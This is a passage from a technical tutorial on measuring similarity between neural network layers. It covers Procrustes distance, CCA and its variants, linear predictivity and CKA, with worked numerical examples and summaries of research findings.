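The matrix VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when all its diagonal entries equal 1, which happens when VᵀQᵀU = I. The best rotation is therefore

Q = UVᵀ

and the distance left after applying it, the Procrustes distance, is

d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σₖ σₖ)

In the four-sample example, XᵀY = 2Q. Both of its singular values are 2, and each layer has a sum of squares of 4, so d² = 4 + 4 − 2·4 = 0. The singular value decomposition also returns the 45-degree rotation exactly.

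Doubling all activations in both layers doubles this distance, so researchers often divide each matrix by the square root of its sum of squares first. The distance then runs from 0 to 1.41. For the cat-and-dog layer and its copy transformed by [3 −2; −2 3], the singular values of XᵀY are 40 and 32, and the sums of squares are 40 and 232. The best rotation turns out to be no rotation at all, and the normalized distance is 0.71. One can also express the result as an angle θ, with

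cos θ = Σₖ σₖ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

which is 0.75 here, or about 42 degrees. As *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) explains, this angle ignores isotropic scaling as well as rotation, whereas the Procrustes distance without normalization ignores only rotation.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that the Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality. The distance is zero exactly when a rotation maps one layer onto the other, which for layers of equal width means exactly when their Gram matrices are equal. Computing it takes on the order of np² + p³ steps, so doubling the width p of very wide layers makes the computation take up to eight times as long. Khosla and Williams add that the formula with singular values also works for layers of different widths, because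 XᵀY is defined for any widths.

If Q is restricted to permutations, the same minimization gives a one-to-one matching distance. Comparing the two distances distinguishes a difference in geometry from a difference in axes. For the rotated pair of 64-neuron layers, the normalized Procrustes distance is 0, but the matching distance is at least √(2 − 2·0.125) ≈ 1.32. The matching distance would be 1.41 if no neuron in one layer correlated with any neuron in the other.

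When there are fewer samples than neurons, the samples span only some of the directions in activation space, so the data don't determine how the recovered rotation Q should act on the rest. Applying Q to samples that weren't used to fit it is a simple test of whether it holds more widely.

### What a rotation changes

The rotated pair of 64 neurons and 128 samples shows how different two layers can look neuron by neuron.

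| Property | X | XQ |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a nonzero activation, per sample | 1 | 64 |
| Samples that tie for a neuron's highest activation | 1 | 64 |
| Length of each sample's activations | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between opposite samples | 2 | 2 |
| Distance between any other two samples | 1.41 | 1.41 |

X is sparse (most of its activations are zero), and each neuron has one sample that activates it most. In the rotated layer no activation is zero, and the inputs that activate a given neuron most make up half the dataset. The rotation preserves the total variance, but in layers where the neurons have unequal variances, it redistributes that variance among them.

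A rotation can also change the sign of an activation. In the first section's example, the lorry's raw activations were 1 and 4. The 37-degree rotation turns them into −1.6 and 3.8, but a ReLU neuron can't output negative values.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) measured how a rotation changes which concepts single neurons detect in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognize places. They compared the image regions where each of the 256 neurons in its conv5 layer responded strongly with regions that people had labelled with concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the neuron's regions and the concept's regions overlapped in more than 4 percent of the total area they covered. After a random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The layer lost no information, because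 applying Qᵀ undoes the rotation.

Khosla and Williams show a similar loss in AlexNet's first layer, where many of the 64 filters detect edges. After a random rotation, hardly any recognizable edge detectors remain. But the loss depends on how the layer is built. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the *Network Dissection* test on two newer image classifiers and found no such loss in layers without an activation function. Neurons in these layers seem no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them.

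## Do two layers carry the same information up to a linear map?

A rotation is one of many linear maps that can relate two layers whose neurons don't match. To test for any linear map, a researcher can try to reproduce each neuron of one layer as a weighted sum of any number of the other layer's neurons. For the rotated pair of 64-neuron layers, these sums reproduce every neuron exactly in both directions.

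### Predicting one layer from the other

Linear regression finds the p2 by p1 matrix of weights B that brings YB as close to X as possible. Linear predictivity is the share of X's variance that this prediction explains:

R²(Y → X) = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

It is 1 if Y determines X through a linear map, and 0 if no neuron of Y correlates with any neuron of X.

The score depends on the direction of the prediction. Suppose X has two neurons with activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and Y has only the first neuron. X predicts Y completely, so R²(X → Y) = 1. Y predicts the first neuron of X completely but explains none of the variance in the second, so R²(Y → X) = 2/4 = 0.5.

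The score also depends on how much each neuron in the predicted layer, X, varies. If the activations of X's second neuron were ten times larger, Y would explain 2/202 of the variance of X, or 1 percent. If they were ten times smaller, Y would explain 99 percent. An invertible linear transformation of Y does not change the score, because the weights in B can adjust to it, but the same transformation of X can change it a lot.

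A regression with many weights can also fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted the weights on four fifths of their images and tested them on the rest, scoring the fit by the average correlation between predicted and actual activations. Linear predictivity still separated families of vision models less clearly than measures that allow fewer transformations.

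### Canonical correlation, step by step

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It first finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each layer, Xw and Yv, so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then finds further pairs in the same way, with each new sum uncorrelated with all earlier sums from its own layer, until the narrower layer has no directions left. If X is the narrower layer and none of its neurons is a linear combination of the others, there are p1 canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

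Klabunde and colleagues give two standard ways to summarize them, the mean and the mean square:

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ₁) / p1

R²CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ₁²) / p1

A computer can find all the correlations at once. It first replaces the columns of X with an orthonormal basis QX, a set of columns that have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and can be combined to give the same sums as the neurons of X. One choice is QX = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). QY does the same for Y. Any sum Xw can then be written as QXa, which has the same length as a, so the correlation between two sums is

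aᵀQXᵀQYb / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of QYᵀQX. The remaining singular values are the other canonical correlations.

For example, let X be the cat-and-dog layer from the first section, and let Y be an invented layer with one neuron that responds mainly to the cat and one that responds mainly to the dog. X and Y are already centered.

| Sample | X | Y |
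|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (5, −2) |
| dog | (1, 3) | (−2, 5) |
| car | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) |
| lorry | (−3, −1) | (−1, −2) |

In each layer, the sum of the two neurons is perpendicular to their difference, so dividing both by their lengths gives an orthonormal basis.

| Sample | X, sum | X, difference | Y, sum | Y, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
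| car | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| lorry | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The sums are identical and separate animals from vehicles. The dot product of the differences is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.6, and each sum is perpendicular to the other layer's difference. Therefore

QYᵀQX = [1 0; 0 0.6]

and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.8 and their mean square is 0.68. The best one-to-one matching of neurons gives 0.69.

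Linear predictivity uses the same two correlations but weights their squares by each direction's share of the variance being predicted. The animal-vehicle direction holds 80 percent of the variance in X, so Y explains 0.8·1² + 0.2·0.6² = 0.87 of X's variance. The same direction holds only 26 percent of the variance in Y, so X explains 0.53 of Y's variance. CCA gives both directions a weight of one half. Kornblith and colleagues show that R²CCA equals the linear predictivity from Y to QX, a version of X in which all directions have equal variance.

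### The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map

Replacing X with XA, where A is an invertible matrix, doesn't change the CCA result, because the neurons of XA have exactly the same set of possible weighted sums as the neurons of X. Raghu and colleagues chose CCA partly for this reason. A follow-up paper, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018), justified the choice by pointing out that a layer's activations usually pass through another linear map, plus a constant, before the network uses them.

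That next map can undo A if its weights change from W to A⁻¹W (see the first section). For example, with the weights (2, −1), the centered cat activations (3, 1) give 2·3 − 1 = 5. The transformation A = [3 −2; −2 3] changes the activations to (7, −3), and A⁻¹W gives the weights (0.8, 0.2). The output is still 0.8·7 − 0.2·3 = 5.

This shows that the next layer could use either set of activations, but not that the network could have produced both. For example, an invertible map can make activations negative, which a ReLU layer can't output. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its own positive number avoids this problem. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled neurons this way in three pretrained image classifiers without changing what they computed. All eight similarity measures that returned a value changed at least slightly. Plain CCA would not have changed,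 since it is unaffected by any invertible linear map.

There is a stronger argument for the last hidden layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that compute the probability of each output y from a dot product:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation for input x, and g(y) is a vector of weights for output y. Many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2, have this form. If two such models give the same probabilities for all inputs, and their activations and output vectors vary in every direction, an invertible linear map must connect their activations. On this view, such maps should not affect a similarity measure, because the output probabilities don't determine which of the linearly related versions a model uses.

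The result no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with very long output vectors, so that each model assigns almost all the probability to one output. The second model in each pair has the same clusters of activations and output vectors as the first, but assigns them to the classes in a different order. As the vectors get longer, the difference between the two models' probabilities shrinks towards zero, yet no linear map turns one set of activations into the other. Some classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, also had very different activations despite similar accuracy. Two models can therefore have a low CCA score and almost identical outputs.

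### Layers with as many neurons as samples

Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure with this invariance can't distinguish between wide layers. With three samples and two neurons, the samples form a triangle in the plane. An invertible linear map can turn any centered triangle into any other, as long as neither is flat, so the measure can't distinguish between them. The same happens with four samples and three neurons, where the samples form a tetrahedron.

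Their Theorem 1, adapted here to centered layers, covers the general case. Let X and Y be n by p activation matrices of rank n − 1, which is the highest rank that centering allows and requires p ≥ n − 1. If a similarity measure s is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every layer Z.

To prove it, remove the last row of X and of Y. Because the columns are centered, that row is minus the sum of the others, so no information is lost and the remaining n − 1 rows are linearly independent. If p is larger than n − 1, add rows perpendicular to these until there are p independent rows. This gives two invertible p by p matrices, X′ and Y′. Now let

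A = X′⁻¹Y′

This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n − 1 rows of that equation show that A turns those rows of X into the rows of Y. It does the same for the last row, which is minus their sum, so XA = Y. By the assumed invariance,

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

In particular, if Z is X, every other full-rank layer of that width gets the same score against X as an exact copy would. For CCA, this means all canonical correlations are 1. Linear regression has the same problem when the predicting layer is this wide. It fits any other layer perfectly on the samples used for fitting, though testing on held-out samples can reveal a bad fit.

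The small example was close to this limit. Centering four samples leaves only three dimensions, and any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line. The first canonical correlation would therefore have been 1 whatever Y contained.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are more samples than neurons, but using that many samples isn't always practical. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, and they find it odd that comparing networks should need more data than training them did. Even with slightly more samples than neurons, unrelated layers can still score highly by chance.

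### Directions with hardly any variance

Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as a dominant one. Suppose X has two uncorrelated neurons, and the first accounts for 99.99 percent of the variance. Layer A shares only the first neuron with X, layer B shares only the second, and each layer has one other neuron that is unrelated to X. Both comparisons give canonical correlations of 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, even though A explains 99.99 percent of the variance of X and B explains only 0.01 percent.

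To show this in general, they write CCA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions in activation space ordered by how much the samples vary along them. Let uᵢ be the pattern of the samples along component i of X, scaled to length 1, and let vⱼ be the same for component j of Y. Then

R²CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p1

The CCA formula contains no variances, so CCA can miss real structure. In separately trained translation models, Kornblith and colleagues found consistent differences in activation scale between two kinds of sublayer. CCA couldn't detect these differences because rescaling the neurons doesn't change its result.

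A direction with low variance may still be important, since the next layer can give it a large weight. The disagreement is partly about whether this often happens in trained networks. Raghu and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and kept only the 25 directions that matched best in a layer of 512 neurons. Without further training, a network using only these directions was nearly as accurate as with the whole layer. This suggests CCA's equal weighting gives too much influence to directions that add little to accuracy, although the researchers chose the 25 for their correlation between networks as well as for variance.

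### Dropping the small components: SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues dealt with minor directions by removing them before the comparison. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), starts with the singular value decomposition of X, whose squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², … are proportional to the variances along the principal components. It keeps the smallest number of components, kX, for which

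σ₁² + … + σ²ₖ ≥ 0.99 · (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where k stands for kX. It does the same for Y and then applies CCA to what remains. If UX and UY contain the kept sample patterns as columns, the canonical correlations are the singular values of UYᵀUX, and the score is their average:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) / min(kX, kY)

The main text of *SVCCA* describes the cutoff as 99 percent of the variance, which is the sum of the squared singular values, but the appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. For singular values of 10 and 1, the first component accounts for 99.01 percent of the squared total but only 91 percent of the unsquared one, so the main text's rule keeps one component and the appendix's rule keeps both.

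Raghu and colleagues illustrate the need for truncation with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, including the 50 from A. The remaining 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and B, and also between A and C. If the noise has little variance, truncation reduces B to 50 components and leaves C at 200. The mean correlation over A's 50 dimensions is still 1 in both comparisons, so only the number of components kept distinguishes B from C.

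SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear transformation only if the transformation doesn't change which directions the SVD step keeps. Rotations and isotropic scaling never change them. Raghu and colleagues observed a loss of invariance with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron separately. This rescaling should leave a CCA score unchanged, but the SVCCA similarity between a batch normalization layer and the layer before it was slightly below perfect.

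The cutoff can also affect the result strongly. In the cat-and-dog example, a cutoff of 70 percent would keep only the animal-vehicle direction of X and only the cat-dog direction of Y, and the score would drop from 0.8 to 0. This cutoff is extreme and the layer is tiny, but Uriot and Izzo (2020) found a similar effect in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*. They used SVCCA to line up the neurons of two networks before combining their weights, and their results depended on how many components they kept.

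Kornblith and colleagues found canonical ridge, a version of CCA that penalizes large weights, less problematic. It reduces the influence of small components gradually instead of truncating them. They show that, suitably normalized, it becomes linear regression if the penalty on one layer grows without limit, and linear CKA if both penalties do. They still prefer not to use it for exploring networks, because the user has to choose the penalties. Truncation is still used, as in *SEIS* (2026), which applies CCA to truncated layers to measure how much information survives when an input image is geometrically transformed.

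### Weighting the correlations

Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions but weighted them unequally. They had compared layers at different points in training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled soon became unrelated to their earlier versions. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise the network didn't need.

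Their method, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the original activations. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical sum from X, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be neuron j of X. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

projection-weighted CCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

The score depends on which layer provides the weights. In the cat-and-dog example, the weights from X are 8 and 4, so the score is (8·1 + 4·0.6)/12 = 0.87. The weights from Y are 6 and 10, which give a score of 0.75.

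To test the method, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of 200-neuron layers that shared some signal directions and had different noise in the rest. As the share of signal directions fell, the plain mean of the correlations fell with it, while the projection-weighted mean stayed fairly steady. SVCCA's results were in between. The researchers made the noise weaker than the signal, which favours any method that gives less weight to low-variance directions.

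The weights make the measure sensitive to linear transformations. The next table shows this by comparing Y with X and with XA, where A = [3 −2; −2 3].

| Measure | X and Y | XA and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SVCCA, 99% cutoff | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SVCCA, 70% cutoff | 0 | 0.60 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from X or XA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Linear predictivity from Y to X or XA | 0.87 | 0.45 |

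Even a rotation can change the projection weights. If one neuron has a dot product of 1 with a canonical sum and the others have 0, the weight is 1. A rotation can change these to four dot products of 0.5 and the rest 0, which raises the weight to 2. Squaring the dot products would prevent this, because the squares add up to 1 in both cases. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns the measure into linear predictivity.

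They list projection-weighted CCA as not invariant to either kind of transformation, while Armenta calls it invariant to all invertible linear maps. The two claims concern different comparisons. When a layer is compared with a linearly transformed copy of itself, all the canonical correlations are 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1. When either is compared with a third layer, the correlations differ from one another, so the average depends on the weights.

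### Early findings on training and width

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to compare each layer at many points in training with its final state. Layers closer to the input generally settled earlier, except at the very top of the network. The researchers called this bottom-up convergence and also saw it in a recurrent network that processed text.

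They then used this pattern to freeze the layers one after another during training, starting from the input. Halfway through training, they froze a layer halfway up the convolutional network. Freezing saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, improved accuracy on new images. This shows that the lower layers could stop learning early without harm, which supports the SVCCA result with evidence that doesn't depend on SVCCA.

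A year later, Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA and found that recurrent language models converge from the bottom layer up. In a deeper model, the pattern changed noticeably when they used the plain mean instead, so at least that result depended on the weighting.

They also compared image classifiers trained from different random starts. Five networks learned the correct CIFAR-10 labels, and five others learned the same set of randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize. Early layers were about equally similar within each group. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks resembled one another no more than they resembled the networks trained on correct labels.

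Morcos and colleagues tested the effect of width by training groups of five networks with between a quarter and seven times the standard number of filters. To keep the comparison fair, they sampled 128 filters from the last layer of every network. Wider networks had more similar activations. The distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with their test accuracy, and the researchers suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without a separate test set. But wider networks were both more similar and more accurate, so width alone could explain the correlation.

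The networks were small, and CCA was a questionable tool for some of the comparisons. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that neither SVCCA nor projection-weighted CCA could reliably identify corresponding layers in separately trained convolutional networks. The finding about width has more support from later work. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA, and Nielsen and colleagues found it again in 2025 in experiments on synthetic data.

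## Do both layers arrange the samples in the same way?

CCA gives its highest score to any two layers related by an invertible linear map, even if they arrange the samples differently. A researcher can check whether two layers arrange the samples alike by comparing their Gram matrices, which contain the dot product of every pair of samples' activations. The most widely used score for this comparison is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the study of neural networks in 2019.

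### The cosine between two Gram matrices

First, center the columns of X and Y and compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Next, write each matrix out as one long list of n² numbers. CKA is the cosine between the two lists:

CKA(X, Y) = Σₛₜ (XXᵀ)ₛₜ (YYᵀ)ₛₜ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The sum is over all pairs of samples s and t, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which we call its length.

As an example, take the cat-and-dog layer X and the layer Y from the previous section. The Gram matrix of Y is

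| | cat | dog | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 29 | −20 | −8 | −1 |
| dog | −20 | 29 | −1 | −8 |
| car | −8 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| lorry | −1 | −8 | 4 | 5 |

The products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ add up to 720. The two matrices have lengths of 33.0 and 53.1, so CKA is 720/(33.0 · 53.1) = 0.41. The mean squared canonical correlation for the same layers was 0.68. CKA is lower partly because the cat and the dog have a dot product of 6 in X and −20 in Y.

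CKA is 1 exactly when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, which means the two layers differ only by a rotation and an isotropic scaling. It is 0 when no neuron in X correlates with any neuron in Y.

### The same number from pairs of neurons

That last condition mentions neurons, although the formula only uses samples. The link is an identity. Let xₛᵢ be the activation of neuron i on sample s, and let xᵢ be the whole column of neuron i. Writing out the dot products in the numerator and changing the order of addition gives

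Σₛₜ (XXᵀ)ₛₜ (YYᵀ)ₛₜ = Σₛₜ (Σᵢ xₛᵢxₜᵢ)(Σⱼ yₛⱼyₜⱼ)

= Σᵢⱼ (Σₛ xₛᵢyₛⱼ)(Σₜ xₜᵢyₜⱼ)

= Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)²

The dot product of two centered columns is n times their covariance, so the numerator is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons. The same identity applies to the two lengths, and the constants cancel:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

In the example, the neurons of X and Y have dot products of 18, 6, 6 and 18. Their squares add up to 324 + 36 + 36 + 324 = 720, as before. The second formula also takes less computation when there are more samples than neurons. With 10,000 photographs and two layers of 512 neurons, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while XᵀY has about 262,000.

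The sum of squared dot products over all pairs of neurons, one from X and one from Y, doesn't change when a rotation mixes the neurons of X. For each neuron y of Y, the dot products with all the neurons of X form the vector Xᵀy. If a rotation Q changes X to XQ, this vector becomes QᵀXᵀy, which is Xᵀy rotated. The rotation changes the vector's entries but not its length, so the sum of the squared entries, which equals the squared length, stays the same.

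For the rotated pair of 64-neuron layers, suppose each neuron has a variance of 1. Before the rotation, 64 of the 4,096 covariances between the layers are 1 and the rest are 0. After the rotation, each is 0.125 or −0.125. The squares add up to 64 in both cases, so CKA stays at 1. The neuron matching score falls sharply because it depends on the largest covariances.

We need to square the covariances here, because the sum of their absolute values rises from 64 to 512. We also need to use covariances rather than correlations, because calculating correlations involves dividing by the neurons' standard deviations, which a rotation can change.

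### Other ways of measuring similarity between samples

The dot product is one choice of kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

The Gaussian kernel is 1 for two samples with identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between their activations grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. A researcher computes it for every pair of the n samples, which gives one n by n matrix per layer. The researcher then centers each matrix by subtracting each entry's row mean and column mean and adding back the overall mean. CKA is again the cosine between the two centered matrices. For dot products, this centering gives the same result as centering the neurons.

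Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between samples. Doubling all activations then doubles σ as well, so the score is still invariant to isotropic scaling. The median distance in the cat-and-dog layer is 5.66, and the kernel gives these similarities:

| σ as a fraction of the median | Cat and dog | Cat and car | Cat and lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
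| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

With a Gaussian kernel, a small width σ makes the CKA score depend on close neighbours. If σ is too small, each sample resembles only itself, both kernel matrices approach the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1 for any two layers without duplicate samples. If σ is very large, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²). Centering turns the squared distances into dot products, so the result approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues found that the Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear kernel by default.

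### Older relatives in statistics and neuroscience

Linear CKA is much older than its use on neural networks. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) points out that Robert and Escoufier published it in 1976 as the RV coefficient. The numerator of kernel CKA, divided by (n − 1)², is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

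Neuroscientists use a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare brains and models. For each system, they calculate how similar or dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are. They then correlate the two systems' values, counting each pair once. This lets them compare a brain region with a network without first matching their neurons.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows how RSA with dot products differs from linear CKA. Both can start from the same two matrices of dot products between samples and end with a cosine, but they remove different things in between. CKA centers the activations and keeps the diagonal, which contains the squared length of each sample's activations. RSA drops the diagonal and subtracts the mean of the remaining entries.

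| Measure | X and Y |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.41 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | 0.13 |
| RSA with dot products | −0.30 |

In this example, the four diagonal entries contribute 680 of the 720 in CKA's numerator, so removing them has a large effect. The diagonal is a much smaller part of the matrix when there are thousands of samples. Still, CKA and RSA scores aren't interchangeable, and neither are RSA scores computed with different distances.

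### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Like CCA, CKA has a form in terms of principal components, with uᵢ and vⱼ again standing for the sample patterns along the components of X and Y. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the squared singular values of X and Y, which are proportional to the variances along these components. The Gram matrices are then

XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ

Multiplying uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products gives (uᵢ · vⱼ)². The components of one layer are perpendicular to each other, so ‖XXᵀ‖² is the sum of the λᵢ². Substituting all this into the definition gives

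CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

The mean squared canonical correlation, R²CCA, weights the same squared overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components. If the layers are equally wide and we first give every direction in both the same variance, linear CKA equals R²CCA.

In the example, both layers have an animal-vehicle component and a component for the remaining difference. The overlap between the layers is 1 for the first component and 0.6 for the second. The components' squared singular values are 32 and 8 in X, and 18 and 50 in Y. The numerator of CKA is 32 · 18 · 1² + 8 · 50 · 0.6² = 576 + 144 = 720. Even if the second overlap were also 1, CKA would only be 0.56, because the layers would still divide their variance differently between the two components.

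### The weighting in layers of 64 neurons

In the "stretched pair", X has 64 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and Y is the same layer with one neuron multiplied by 10. Every neuron has a perfect match and all the canonical correlations are 1. In units where λᵢ = 1 for every component of X, the stretched neuron has μ = 100, so

CKA = (100 + 63) / (√64 · √(100² + 63)) = 163/802.5 = 0.20

The stretched neuron dominates the Gram matrix of Y, so two samples that differ mainly in that neuron's activation are far apart in Y and much closer in X. The CKA score reflects this real change in geometry, but in a ReLU network, dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 would cancel the stretch and leave the output unchanged. Setting the neuron's activation to zero for every sample would destroy information, but CKA would only fall to 0.99.

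The weighting can also raise the score. In the "one-shared-direction pair", each layer again has 64 uncorrelated directions. One is common to both layers, and the other 63 in X are unrelated to the other 63 in Y. If all directions have equal variance, CKA and R²CCA are both 1/64, or 0.016. The next table shows the effect of increasing the shared direction's standard deviation in both layers.

| Standard deviation of the shared direction, relative to the others | Share of total variance | R²CCA | Linear CKA |
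|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.016 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.016 | 0.99 |

Linear predictivity equals the share of variance in the second column, so it also rises, but much more slowly than CKA. CKA weights each direction by its variance in one layer times its variance in the other, so a direction with 10 times the standard deviation in both layers counts 10,000 times as much. A direction with an eighth of the variance can bring CKA above 0.5 if the rest is spread thinly over many directions.

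### Should high-variance directions count for more?

Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting with the first section's argument about training. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer on the activations to reduce squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a principal component by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the variance along that component and η is the step size. If ηλ is 0.5 for one component, it is 0.005 for a component with a hundredth of the variance. After ten steps, 0.1 percent of the error remains along the first and 95 percent along the second. Rescaling a direction changes its variance, and therefore how quickly the next layer learns from it relative to other directions.

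They also examined which directions two separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers shared. They multiplied the component patterns uᵢ of one network by the Gram matrix of the other. If the geometries were the same, each pattern would keep its direction and be scaled by λᵢ. This was roughly true only of the largest components. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons, the two networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

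In another experiment, they made a convolutional network eight times as deep, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer supported this result. Their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

These results suggest that high-variance directions are reproducible and often useful, but low-variance directions can also be important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found clear cases of this. They trained small networks to answer two questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks answered both perfectly, even for new strings, but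 the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, reported shares of over 50 percent for the easy answer and around 5 percent for the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used both directions. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other, then added multiples of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. A large enough change reversed the network's answer to one question on every input without affecting its answer to the other. The answer to the hard question needed a smaller change because it occupied less variance, but it was no less important to the output.

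Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training on the hard question first narrowed it but didn't close it. A feature present in only 10 percent of the training examples also had less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the networks output both perfectly. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, so networks that give the same answers may have different geometries.

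This can make a comparison seriously misleading. The researchers trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them using RSA. Two networks that both solved two odd-or-even problems looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only easy features. Euclidean and cosine distances gave similar results.

They didn't repeat this comparison with CKA, but the formula shows how each answer's share of the variance could affect the result. Suppose that in each network the easy answer accounts for 50 percent of the variance, along one direction, and the hard answer for 5 percent, along another. The remaining 45 percent is spread evenly over 100 directions unrelated between the networks. Two networks that share both answers then have a CKA of 0.99. CKA is 0.98 if they share only the easy answer and 0.01 if they share only the hard one.

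The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In residual networks trained on pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour first. Training with Adam, a common optimizer, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. These tasks were designed so that every feature mattered equally. In ordinary classifiers, variance may reflect importance more closely, but a researcher can't establish that from the activations alone.

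A high CKA is therefore good evidence that the directions with the most variance match across the two layers, but weak evidence about the rest. One simple check is to remove the largest principal component from both layers and recompute CKA. In the example where the layers share only one direction, with a standard deviation ten times that of the others, CKA would fall from 0.99 to 0.

### Which scores imply which

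For two layers of equal width with no redundant neurons, a perfect score on one measure has these consequences for the others. A perfect Procrustes score is a distance of 0 after normalization.

| Perfect score on | Forces a perfect score on | Doesn't force a perfect score on |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | CCA, linear predictivity | CKA, Procrustes |
| CCA | Linear predictivity | One-to-one matching, CKA, Procrustes |
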